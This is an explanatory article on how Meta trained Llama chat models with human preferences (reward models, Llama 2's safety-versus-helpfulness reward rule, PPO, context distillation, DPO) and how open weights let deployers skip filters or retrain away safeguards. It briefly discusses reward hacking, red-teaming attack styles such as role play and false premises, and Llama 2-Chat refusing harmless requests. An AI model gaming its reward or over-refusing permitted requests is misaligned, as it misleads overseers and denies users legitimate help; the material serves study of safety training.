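# Preference Training and Deployer-Side Filters in Meta's Llama Models

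## Llama releases and the basics of preference training

Llama is a family of large language models (programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next) that Meta has released since February 2023. Meta let outsiders download the models and run them on their own machines, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic keep their flagship models on servers they control and sell access to them.

Meta made the Llama models safer by training the chat versions on people's judgements of which answers were better or safer, and by publishing separate filter programs that deployers can use to check the text going into and out of a model. In April 2026 a new family, Muse, replaced Llama as Meta's main line. Muse was closed at first and has been partly open since August.

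### From raw text to a chat model

The developer first pretrains the model on a very large body of text, adjusting it to get better at predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of one). The numbers adjusted, which determine the model's output, are called parameters or weights. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta pretrained its second generation of models on 2 trillion tokens from public sources, excluding data from its own products. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) reports 15.6 trillion tokens for the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters.

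A pretrained model has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, but it is not yet an assistant. It may well continue a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common in text. Next-token prediction also doesn't train it to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions.

Supervised fine-tuning deals with the first problem and part of the second. People write prompts and good answers, and the developer trains the model to reproduce the answers. One annotator for Llama 2 wrote a request for a poem about the first ten chemical elements, and then the poem. Another wrote a request for a brutal roast full of swearing, and then a polite refusal. Touvron and colleagues stopped at 27,540 such examples. They set aside millions from outside datasets because a smaller, cleaner collection gave better results.

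Meta then compared 180 of the handwritten answers with the tuned model's own and found the model's answers often just as good. A model that imitates annotators also imitates their weaker answers, and it cannot write better than the best of them. Judging is also easier than writing. Many people who could not write a decent sonnet can tell which of two is better. So Meta moved its annotation effort from writing answers to comparing them.

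### A prompt, two answers and a choice

Suppose a rater asks, "Which household cleaners are dangerous to mix?" and gets two answers. One warns that bleach gives off toxic gas when mixed with ammonia or an acid such as vinegar, and advises getting fresh air if that happens. The other declines to discuss hazardous chemicals. The rater marks the first as better. The prompt and the two ranked answers make up one item of preference data.

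The example is invented, but it follows the procedure Touvron and colleagues used. Their raters wrote the prompts. The two answers came from two variants of the model, with different settings for randomness, so that they would not be nearly identical. The rater chose one and said whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered "unsure"). Meta collected about 1.4 million of these comparisons.

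No rater can sit beside a model in training and grade every answer, so the developer trains a second model to stand in for the raters. This reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. In its basic form the training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the answer the rater chose, $y_r$ the one the rater rejected, $r$ the score, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Say the reward model gives the bleach warning 1.2 and the refusal 0.4. The difference is 0.8, $\sigma(0.8)$ is about 0.69, and the loss is about 0.37. Had it scored them the other way round, the loss would have been about 1.17, and training would have pushed the two scores harder in the right direction. Only the gap between the scores matters here; a score of 1.2 means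 nothing by itself. After enough comparisons the reward model can score answers that no person has ever read.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chat model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Meta used two versions of this for Llama 2. In rejection sampling, the chat model produces several answers to a prompt and the developer trains it on the highest-scoring one, much as if an annotator had written it. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the model gives one answer per prompt and its parameters change during training, so each new answer comes from an already altered model. Meta used only rejection sampling in the earlier rounds and added PPO at the end.

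The reward model's scores become less reliable as the chat model improves, because the chat model's answers drift away from the ones the reward model was trained on. Touvron and colleagues therefore collected comparisons in weekly batches, using the latest versions of the chat model. A chat model can also learn to give answers that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. The team kept outside preference datasets in the reward model's training data partly to guard against this.

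The cleaning question is also an easy case, since the most helpful answer is safe. Instructions for a bomb, however, would help the person asking but break Meta's safety guidelines. Because helpfulness and safety can conflict, Meta trained a separate reward model for each for Llama 2. For Llama 3.1 it switched to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chat model directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model in the loss or a reinforcement learning loop.

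Tuning greatly reduced toxic output in Meta's own English-language test of Llama 2. On the ToxiGen benchmark, the share of toxic output from the 70-billion-parameter model fell from 24.60% for the pretrained version to 0.01% for the chat version. The test covered only one kind of harm.

### Open weights and hosted models

Once training ends, a model is a large file of numbers plus some fairly standard code to run it. If the developer publishes the file, the model has open weights. According to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*, developers can modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, while a proprietary model remains under its creator's control.

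Most people reach a proprietary model through a website, an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send prompts to the company's servers and receive answers. The customer never holds the model's parameters. The company can log requests, block some of them, replace the model or close an account. It can't do any of this to a copy on someone else's computer. The smaller text build of Muse Glimmer is a single 16.8-gigabyte file, and according to Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the model runs on consumer hardware without network access.

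A model's deployer is whoever runs it, such as a bank with a customer-service bot or a student running the model on a gaming PC. Meta is the deployer of any model that only it serves. Anyone can deploy a downloadable model, including companies that sell API access to it, so a model available through an API is not necessarily closed. Together AI, Groq and several others offered Muse Spark Open this way on the day of its release.

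Llama 2's weights are open, but they came with a licence and an acceptable use policy that prohibit unlawful uses, among others. Meta can enforce these terms much more easily against a company with a legal department than against an anonymous downloader.

### The releases, 2023 to 2026

| Release | Date | Weights | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 24 February 2023 | open, pretrained only | non-commercial |
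| Llama 2 and Llama 2-Chat | 18 July 2023 | open | Llama licence, commercial use allowed |
| Llama 3 | 18 April 2024 | open | Llama 3 licence |
| Llama 3.1 | 23 July 2024 | open | updated Llama 3 licence |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | open | Llama licence |
| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | closed | Meta's website and app, private API preview |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August 2026 | open | Apache 2.0, a permissive standard licence |
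| Muse Spark Open | 15 October 2026 | open | Muse Model License, limited commercial terms |

Llama 1 had no chat version, so anyone who wanted safety training had to add it. Llama 2-Chat was the first release to receive safety training and red-teaming from Meta. In red-teaming, testers attack a model to find out where it fails. Meta trained a 34-billion-parameter version but delayed its release because it lacked time to red-team it. Meta also supplied code examples for simple checks on the user's input and the model's output.

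Meta (2024) announced Llama 3 with a set of developer tools: Llama Guard 2, which filters prompts and answers, and Code Shield and CyberSec Eval 2, which deal with code security. Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3* lists supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling, PPO and DPO as the post-training methods for the April models. Llama 3.1, released in July, dropped PPO and kept DPO, so the common description of Llama 3 as replacing PPO with DPO is right only for that release. The Llama Team said it did so because complex reinforcement learning algorithms tend to be less stable and harder to scale. Meta released Llama Guard 3 alongside Llama 3.1.

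Less is publicly known about Llama 4. *Muse Glimmer* (2026), by the model-benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, rates Llama 4 Maverick as less open than Muse Glimmer, partly because Meta disclosed less about Maverick's methods. Llama 4 was Meta's last open-weight release for 16 months.

Muse Spark broke with Meta's practice of releasing its models openly. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called it a pivot from the company's open-source strategy, and The Indian Express (2026) said Meta turned to closed models because it had fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) attributes the model's refusals in areas such as biological and chemical weapons to filtering of the pretraining data, later safety training, and guardrails in the surrounding system. Meta also tested the model against its Advanced AI Scaling Framework,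 a policy it set out the same day in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), and found the model within safe margins "given its deployment context". That qualification matters because in April the context was Meta's own services and a few selected API customers.

Muse Glimmer is a much smaller model, with 30 billion parameters, which Meta trained on the outputs of Muse Spark. Its safety training focused on agents, which are models that use tools and take actions for a user. The examples covered permissions, the limits of tool use, and instructions that attackers hide in web pages or documents. Meta then used reinforcement learning to penalise policy violations and reward helpful answers to legitimate requests. Meta judged Glimmer too weak to count as frontier AI under its framework, but still assessed its risk and rated it moderate or lower. For cyberattacks and loss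 of control, Meta inferred that rating from the stronger Muse Spark 1.0.

Muse Spark Open is the downloadable form of Muse Spark 1.2, with new safety training meant specifically for a model that Meta would not be supervising. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model met the framework's thresholds for release. Meta published a model card that day and promised the full evaluation report for later. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Meta is keeping the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary, and that Alexandr Wang, who leads its AI work, gave security and performance as the reasons.

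### Inside the weights and around the model

Supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO all change a model's parameters, so any caution they produce is included in every copy of the model. A filter such as Llama Guard is a separate program that checks the prompt before it reaches the model, or the answer before it reaches the user, and blocks what violates the policy. Meta describes its approach to Llama as system-centric, with protections at every layer, and expects deployers to build some of those layers.

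When Meta hosts a model, it controls both the model and the filters around it, but it loses control of both once it releases the weights. Anyone deploying the model can then leave out the filters without any special skill. Meta's model card for Glimmer strongly recommends running the model inside a larger system with additional guardrails, but Meta cannot enforce this. Meta also tested common uses of Glimmer with input and output filters in place, so those results describe a safer setup than the model without filters, which many people will download.

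Meta tried to address this gap in Muse Spark Open with extra safety training. According to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), written by the Meta team that works on the PyTorch machine-learning software, the training is meant to make the model more robust against misuse when it runs without system guardrails. This helps if a deployer skips the filters, but it may not help if the deployer changes the weights. The same post announces that Meta's own training software already supports further fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the model. Businesses want this so they can adapt the model to their work, but the same tools will also train it on data that rewards harmful answers.

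Meta released pretrained versions of Llama 2 and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, without preference training, alongside the chat versions. Touvron and colleagues told users of the pretrained models to be particularly cautious and to take extra steps in tuning and deployment.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can alter them, so any assessment of the value of safety training has to distinguish between ordinary deployers, who run the model as released, and those who set out to remove its safeguards.

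Another, older objection came from inside Meta. Yann LeCun, who was the company's chief AI scientist for many years before he left, dismissed tuning language models on human feedback as a way to make them controllable. Meanwhile, Meta's Llama teams were collecting comparisons by the million and training on them. Either their results count against his view, or he wanted a kind of control that preference training was never going to provide.

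## Llama 2: separate reward models for helpfulness and safety

Meta trained Llama 2-Chat in rounds, each time improving the reward models with a new batch of comparisons and then using those models to train the next version of the chat model. Touvron and colleagues named the versions RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5 and published the formulas and most of the settings.

Safety training began before the preference-training cycle, with annotators writing prompts meant to draw unsafe answers and then the safe answers they thought the model should give. They worked from lists of risk categories (crime, hateful or harmful behaviour, and unqualified medical, legal or financial advice) and attack styles, such as role play, false premises and deliberate misspelling. Under Meta's guidelines, a good answer dealt with any immediate danger, explained the risks, and added further information where possible. After a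 few thousand of these examples, the model's safe answers were often more detailed than the average annotator's, so Meta stopped collecting them and relied on preference comparisons.

### The comparisons

Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The first batch had 5,561 and the last 249,356, because Meta kept adding annotators and they got faster with practice. Annotators wrote simple prompts at first and harder ones later. A typical item was a conversation of about four turns with two competing answers. Nathan Lambert estimates in his Interconnects newsletter (*Llama 2 follow-up*, 2023) that this data cost about $8 million.

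Annotators had to pass four tests before they could start. One had 31 questions on grading and ranking answers, and candidates passed only if they agreed with Meta's team on more than 26 of them. The preference data therefore comes from people whom Meta chose partly because they agreed with its team's judgments.

Over the 14 batches, the share of "negligibly better" ratings rose sharply and the share of strong preferences fell. By the later batches, the chat model was usually producing two good answers, and raters struggled to tell which was better.

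Meta ran the helpfulness and safety comparisons under separate instructions. For helpfulness, raters judged how well an answer met the request. For safety, they wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe behaviour and picked the safer answer. They also labelled each safety pair:

- In 18% of pairs the chosen answer was safe and the other unsafe.
- In 47% both answers were safe.
- In 35% both were unsafe.

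Meta left out pairs in which the rater had chosen an unsafe answer over a safe one, assuming that people would also prefer the safer answer. The reward models were therefore not trained on any counterexamples to this assumption. In 82% of the safety data, the two answers had the same label, so the rater was choosing between two safe answers or two unsafe ones.

### From comparisons to scores

Meta built both reward models from copies of a chat model, replacing the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number. Each reward model therefore started with the same knowledge as the model it would grade. A reward model with less knowledge might give high scores to invented facts.

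The basic loss for training a reward model treats every comparison alike, whether the rater thought one answer far better or could hardly tell them apart. To use the strength of the preference, Meta subtracted a margin:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r) - m(r)\big)$$

The margin $m(r)$ depends only on the rating. Meta tried a small version, with margins of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better", and a large one with 3, 2, 1 and 0. In the earlier cleaning example, the reward model gave the chosen answer 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, for a loss of about 0.37. With the small margin, the loss would rise to about 0.80 if the rater had marked the chosen answer "significantly better", and to about 0.49 for "slightly better". The margin therefore trains the reward model to score answers further apart when raters found them more different.

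The margin improved accuracy modestly. On Meta's helpfulness test, accuracy on the "significantly better" pairs rose from 79.1% without a margin to 80.4% with the small one and 80.7% with the large one. Average accuracy over all pairs rose from 62.5% to 63.0% with the small margin and 62.9% with the large one. The margin also pushed scores towards the extremes, and Touvron and colleagues warned that PPO can be sensitive to such changes.

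For the safety model Meta added another term to the loss, which trained the model to tell safe answers from unsafe ones. Ranking fixes only the gap between two scores, so it gives no reason why a particular score should mean "unsafe", yet Meta wanted to use a fixed cut-off. With the extra term, the share of unsafe answers scoring below 0.5 rose from 73.0% to 90.4%, while average ranking accuracy rose by less than one point, from 63.7% to 64.5%. (The scores here run from 0 to 1, after the logistic function.)

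Researchers are still working on this problem. *Pragma-VL* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, trains its reward model on pairs of answers to learn their ranking and on individually graded answers to set the absolute level of the scores.

Meta trained the helpfulness model on all of its helpfulness comparisons, plus samples from its safety data and public datasets. It trained the safety model on its safety comparisons and Anthropic's public harmlessness comparisons, with 10% helpfulness data mixed in. The added helpfulness data helped most on pairs in which both answers were safe, so the rater was presumably choosing on other grounds.

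### The case for two reward models

Earlier work at Anthropic had found that helpfulness and safety sometimes trade off. A single reward model trained on both has to identify the better answer and also whether the prompt is an attack, because detail can improve an answer to an ordinary prompt but make an answer to an attack worse. Touvron and colleagues thought that two separate models would each have an easier task.

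Meta tested the reward models' accuracy on comparisons held back from training. A reward model is correct when it gives the higher score to the answer the rater chose, so random guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Reward model | Meta helpfulness | Meta safety | Anthropic Helpful | Anthropic Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteamSHP-XL | 52.8% | 43.8% | 66.8% | 34.2% |
| Open Assistant | 53.8% | 53.4% | 67.7% | 68.4% |
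| GPT-4, asked to pick the better answer | 58.6% | 58.1% | not tested | not tested |
| Meta's safety model | 56.2% | 64.5% | 55.4% | 74.7% |
| Meta's helpfulness model | 63.2% | 62.8% | 72.0% | 71.0% |

SteamSHP-XL, a public reward model trained on judgements of helpfulness, shows the conflict between helpfulness and safety most clearly. It ranked the two answers in the wrong order on about two-thirds of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. A chat model trained to maximize its scores would probably have become more harmful.

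On Meta's own safety test, the safety model beat the helpfulness model by only 64.5% to 62.8%. On the helpfulness test, the helpfulness model won by seven points. Meta had also trained the helpfulness model on some safety data, which may explain why it did nearly as well as the safety model on safety.

The averages look poor for a system meant to steer a chat model, but they mix easy pairs with pairs that even people find hard. Touvron and colleagues broke them down by the strength of the rater's preference:

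| Test set | Reward model | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better/unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta safety | safety | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% |
| Meta safety | helpfulness | 89.9% | 73.2% | 63.8% | 54.5% |
| Meta helpfulness | safety | 64.6% | 57.5% | 53.8% | 52.2% |
| Meta helpfulness | helpfulness | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% |

When one answer was safe and the other unsafe, the safety reward model ranked them correctly 94.3% of the time. Its accuracy was 56.9% when both were safe and 59.9% when both were unsafe, which is not much better than guessing. Pairs of these two kinds made up most of the test.

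Touvron and colleagues report no single reward model trained on all the data for comparison, so the results above don't measure what Meta gained by splitting it. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) comes closer, because it compares two kinds of label for the same questions and answers: one overall preference, and separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers tuned Alpaca models, which belong to the Llama family, on each kind and report that the separate labels significantly improved safety. The training method also differed, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of separating the labels.

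Many later projects kept the separation in some form. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) uses a helpfulness model built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and a safety model built on the 8-billion-parameter version. *Pragma-VL* uses one model with a separate scoring head for each goal.

### Combining the two scores

A chat model in training needs one reward per answer, so Meta had to turn two scores into one. It did not average them. It wrote a rule that picks one of the two:

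$$R_c(g \mid p) = \begin{cases} R_h(g \mid p) & \text{if } p \text{ has no risk tag and } R_s(g \mid p) \ge 0.15 \\ R_s(g \mid p) & \text{in every other case} \end{cases}$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, $g$ the answer, $R_s$ the safety score and $R_h$ the helpfulness score. Meta tagged the prompts in its dataset that might draw unsafe answers, and for these the reward is the safety score. For all other prompts, the reward is the safety score if it is below 0.15 and the helpfulness score otherwise.

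For example, an untagged prompt might have two answers. Answer A has a safety score of 0.10 and a helpfulness score of 0.90, and answer B has a safety score of 0.30 and a helpfulness score of 0.60. Answer A's safety score is below the cut-off, so its reward is 0.10 and its helpfulness score is ignored. Answer B's safety score is above the cut-off, so its reward is its helpfulness score, 0.60. B therefore gets the higher reward.

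Meta then applied the logit function, $\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$, to the result, which undoes the logistic function and returns the score to an unbounded scale. Answer A's reward becomes −2.20 and B's becomes 0.41.

If the same prompt carries a risk tag, the rule uses safety scores for both answers. A still gets 0.10, or −2.20, while B drops to 0.30, or −0.85. B still wins, but by less, and neither answer is any longer a good one by this measure. Two more answers show where the rule gives odd results:

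| Answer | Safety score | Helpfulness score | Reward, untagged prompt (logit) | Reward, tagged prompt (logit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 (−2.20) | 0.10 (−2.20) |
| B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 (0.41) | 0.30 (−0.85) |
| C | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.90 (2.20) | 0.16 (−1.66) |
| D | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.20 (−1.39) | 0.95 (2.94) |

Answer C is only slightly safer than A, but on an untagged prompt it gets a reward of 0.90, compared with 0.10 for A, and ranks first. The reward changes abruptly when the safety score crosses 0.15, so a small error by the safety model near that threshold can reverse the ranking.

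Answer D has the scores that Meta's reward models gave a real refusal to help someone cheat customers with cars that don't run. It wins easily on a tagged prompt, but an answer with these scores would lose to B and C on an untagged one. So if a harmless prompt has a risk tag, a refusal that scores high on safety gets a high reward, however unhelpful it is. Meta did find that its chat model sometimes refused harmless requests.

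In a less clear-cut real case, a detailed explanation of how the organisers of a Ponzi scheme set it up scored 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness. Under the rule, the reward would be 0.21 if the prompt had a tag, but 0.98 if it did not, which would encourage explanations of this kind. Lambert liked the technique but thought it needed more work, because Meta had not settled what to do when the two scores strongly disagree.

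*Safe RLHF* (2023) proposes another way to combine the goals. It trains a reward model for helpfulness and a "cost" model for harm, then tunes the chat model to maximize reward while keeping the cost within a limit. Both scores influence training throughout, whereas Llama 2's rule discards one of them for each answer. This makes the training procedure more complicated, because the weight on harm has to change as the model gets closer to the limit or further from it.

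### The 0.15 cut-off

Touvron and colleagues report that on Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers the cut-off flags are unsafe (its precision), and it flags 55% of all unsafe answers (its recall).

If 35% of pairs have two unsafe answers and 18% have one, as labeled, then roughly 44% of the answers are unsafe. Out of 1,000 answers, the cut-off would flag about 242 of the 440 unsafe ones and miss the other 198. It would also flag about 30 safe answers.

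Meta evidently cared more about avoiding false alarms. A higher cut-off would catch more unsafe answers (at 0.5 the safety model caught 90.4%), but it would also penalize more good ones. The low recall matters less than it seems to, because the safety score applies to tagged prompts whatever its level. The 45% of unsafe answers that the cut-off misses matter mainly on untagged prompts, where the people preparing the dataset did not expect trouble. An unsafe answer to an untagged prompt is rewarded for helpfulness if its safety score is above 0.15.

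The precision of 0.89 is probably also too high for ordinary use, because Meta measured it on prompts written to provoke unsafe answers. Ordinary prompts rarely lead to unsafe answers, so even a low false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags. If only 10 in 1,000 answers to ordinary prompts were unsafe, and the safety model wrongly flagged about 5% of safe answers, as it did in the test, it would flag about 5 unsafe answers and 53 safe ones. The false alarm rate on ordinary prompts may be much lower, but Touvron and colleagues don't report it.

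### Whitening and the drift penalty

After the logit, Meta "whitened" the rewards, which means shifting and rescaling them so that they average zero and have a standard deviation of one. If the four answers in the table made up a whole batch, their rewards on an untagged prompt would become −1.15, 0.38, 1.44 and −0.67. The order stays the same. Whitening keeps training stable, and it puts the rewards on a fixed scale so that Meta can weigh them against a penalty:

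$$R(g \mid p) = \tilde{R}_c(g \mid p) - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(g \mid p) \,\|\, \pi_0(g \mid p)\big)$$

$\tilde{R}_c$ is the whitened reward, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_0$ is the original model. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities of $\pi_\theta$ have moved from those of $\pi_0$. The constant $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for this divergence. Meta used 0.01 for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models and 0.005 for the two larger ones.

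Answers in Meta's comparison data averaged 234 tokens. If the new model gives each token of such an answer a log-probability 0.2 higher than the original model did, the total difference is about 47. The penalty is then about 0.47 standard deviations of reward for a small model and 0.23 for a large one. So the model can change its answers, but only if the reward model scores the new ones noticeably higher.

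The penalty guards against reward hacking, but Lambert argued that the risk remains. He wrote that a reward model that agrees with raters only 65–75% of the time is an incomplete guide, and that training against it for too long produces a model that overdoes whatever the reward model favours. He blamed this for part of Llama 2-Chat's tendency to refuse innocent requests.

### Rejection sampling, then PPO

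Meta used only rejection sampling up to RLHF-V4, then ran PPO on the resulting model. *Lecture 2* of the RLHF Book presents rejection sampling as the last step in the simplest complete path from a pretrained model to a preference-tuned one, and as the step that reinforcement learning later replaces.

Rejection sampling works only if the best of several answers is clearly better than the typical one. Touvron and colleagues checked this by drawing up to 100 answers per prompt. As they drew more, the median reward score stayed flat while the highest kept rising.

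The answers also have to differ from each other, which depends on the temperature, the setting that controls randomness. After RLHF, the best temperature for drawing 10 to 100 answers was between 1.2 and 1.3. The best value shifted during training, so Meta had to adjust the temperature.

Only the 70-billion-parameter model went through this procedure. Meta trained the smaller chat models on the large model's winning answers, so their behaviour is partly copied from it.

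At first, each version learned only from answers written by the previous version. RLHF-V3 was worse than its predecessors at rhyming lines of poetry, even though the models were improving overall. Meta then began to include the best answers from all earlier versions in the training data, and the problem went away. Training towards a score can apparently weaken abilities that the score doesn't measure well.

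PPO works in smaller steps. In each round, the model answered 512 prompts and the answers were scored with the combined reward. A clipping rule removed any benefit from changing an answer's probability by more than about 20% in one round. Meta ran 200 to 400 rounds for each model, using results on held-out prompts to decide whether to stop early. For the largest model, a round took about 330 seconds and a full run took between 18 and 37 hours.

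The overall change is visible in how two versions of the model responded when Meta asked them for a scam email requesting $10,000. The version with only supervised fine-tuning wrote a convincing plea from a stranded, robbed traveller. RLHF-V5, after PPO, refused and suggested legitimate ways to communicate.

Touvron and colleagues compared a version of the model trained with the adversarial prompts in the RLHF stage to one trained without them. With the prompts, safety scores on the safety test rose and fewer were very low, while helpfulness scores on the helpfulness test hardly changed. Meta's own reward models produced both sets of scores, so the result depends on how reliable those models are.

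### Safety context distillation

A chat model often behaves more safely if its prompt begins with an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant". Meta used a technique called context distillation to train Llama 2 to behave this way without the instruction. Meta put a safety instruction in front of adversarial prompts, let the model answer, and then fine-tuned the model on those answers with the instruction removed.

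Annotators had already labelled prompts by risk category, so Meta could also tailor its instructions to each category. For a prompt about disinformation, for example, Meta instructed the model to refute the false claim, add evidence and point to further reading. These instructions raised safety scores more than general ones did.

Context distillation can also make a good answer worse. Asked whether the Republican Party's symbol is an elephant because its members are fat and lazy, the model originally explained that the symbol came from a cartoon by Thomas Nast. After context distillation, it lectured on stereotypes and left out the cartoon. Meta therefore used the technique only on adversarial prompts, and kept the new answer only if the safety reward model scored it higher than the old one. That check catches answers that are less safe, but it can't reliably catch ones that are only vaguer,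 because it doesn't use the helpfulness reward model.

### How Meta measured the results

Meta used the reward models to choose between versions during development because human evaluation was slow and expensive. This is risky because the versions were trained to score well on those reward models. As a check, Touvron and colleagues asked three annotators to grade answers on a seven-point scale and found that the average reward score rose with the human grade. They also scored versions with a more general reward model trained on public data and saw no sign that its scores were diverging from those of Meta's own reward models.

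Meta compared Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT (the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5) on 1,586 safety prompts and 584 helpfulness prompts. From RLHF-V3 onwards, Meta's reward models scored Llama 2-Chat higher more than half the time for both safety and helpfulness. Touvron and colleagues acknowledged that the reward models might favour Llama 2-Chat, so they repeated the comparison with GPT-4 as the judge. The advantage shrank, but the latest version still won more than 60% of the time. In a first post on Llama 2, Lambert found no sign that Meta would release the reward models or its preference data, so outsiders couldn't check the first result.

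Human raters judged the 70-billion-parameter chat model and ChatGPT to be much closer. For each of about 4,000 prompts, three raters compared two answers side by side and judged which was better, meaning helpful while also safe and honest. The chat model won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. Excluding ties, as Meta did in its headline chart of GPT-4's verdicts, it won about 53%. The 34-billion-parameter version won more than 75% of comparisons with Vicuna and Falcon, open models of similar size.

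Agreement between raters was moderate at best. Meta measured it with Gwet's AC2, on which 1 means perfect agreement, and got values between 0.37 and 0.55 depending on the pair of models. The lowest values came from close comparisons, such as the one with ChatGPT. Because raters often disagreed, a lead of 3.5 points is weak evidence that one model is better than the other.

The prompts also included no coding or reasoning tasks, and raters judged only the last answer in a conversation. The result depended partly on the system prompt, the standing instruction that a deployer gives a model. Meta had given ChatGPT the same safety-focused system prompt as its own model. When it reran the comparison without a system prompt for ChatGPT, Llama 2-Chat's share of wins rose from 36% to 44%.

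The safety evaluation used about 2,000 adversarial prompts and a five-point scale, on which 1 or 2 counted as a violation. Three raters judged each answer and the majority decided. Agreement was far higher than on helpfulness, averaging 0.92 for Llama 2-Chat's answers. Llama 2-Chat's violation rate was comparable to or lower than those of the other models, including ChatGPT. Falcon also had a low rate, but Touvron and colleagues found that its answers were often only a sentence or two long, which made them less likely to be harmful but also less helpful. All the models had more violations in multi-turn conversations than on single prompts. Llama 2-Chat did worst on unqualified advice, sometimes because it left out a disclaimer.

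Touvron and colleagues say that the standards behind these safety ratings were probably biased towards their own models. Meta wrote the guidelines, trained the model to follow them, and then had raters apply Meta's standards to every model's answers. A low violation rate shows that the training taught the model Meta's policy, but it is weaker evidence that a competitor with a different policy was less safe.

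Meta also used red-teaming to measure safety without relying on a fixed set of prompts. Over several months, more than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law, tried to break successive versions of the model. Meta counted how many prompts each person could write per hour that drew violating answers. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the number fell from 1.8 to 0.45. Experts could still get a violation roughly every two hours using only prompts, without changing the model's weights.

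## Llama 3: direct preference optimisation

Meta finished Llama 2's training with PPO, but for Llama 3.1 it switched to DPO, a Stanford method then about a year old. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a developer can aim at the same optimum as RLHF by minimising a single loss.

### How the reward model drops out

The derivation begins with the penalised reward already familiar from Llama 2. RLHF looks for the model $\pi_\theta$ that maximises

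$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model, usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning.

This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The best model's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward, then divided by $Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ is the sum of these products over every possible answer, so the probabilities add up to 1. A language model can write so many answers that computing $Z(x)$ is impractical, so the formula is of little direct use.

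Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the best model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The fraction is an answer's probability under the best model divided by its probability under the reference model. Its logarithm is the answer's log-probability gain, which is positive if the answer has become more likely and negative if it has become less likely.

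Training a reward model on preference data uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both answers and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. What remains is $\beta$ times the difference between the two gains. Rafailov and colleagues put this into the ordinary reward-model loss, with the model in training in place of the best model, and got the DPO loss:

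$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

As before, $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one.

A toy case shows the cancellation. Suppose a model can give only two answers to the question about household cleaners, the bleach warning and the refusal, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. Let the rewards be 1.2 and 0.4, as before, and set $\beta$ to 1. The best model then gives the warning a probability of 0.69 and the refusal 0.31. Their gains are 0.32 and −0.48, which differ by 0.8, as the rewards do. $\log Z(x)$ is 0.88 here, but it cancels when one gain is subtracted from the other, so it doesn't need to be computed. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the same rewards would raise the warning's probability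 above 0.999.

The chat model therefore also serves as a reward model, and its implied score for any answer is $\beta$ times the answer's gain. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, any reward function that fits the standard model of human preferences has an equivalent in this form, differing from it only by a constant for each prompt.

### The loss with β at 0.1

Meta set $\beta$ to 0.1 for Llama 3.1. When training begins, the chat model is identical to the reference model, so every gain is zero and the loss on every pair is $-\log \sigma(0)$, or 0.693.

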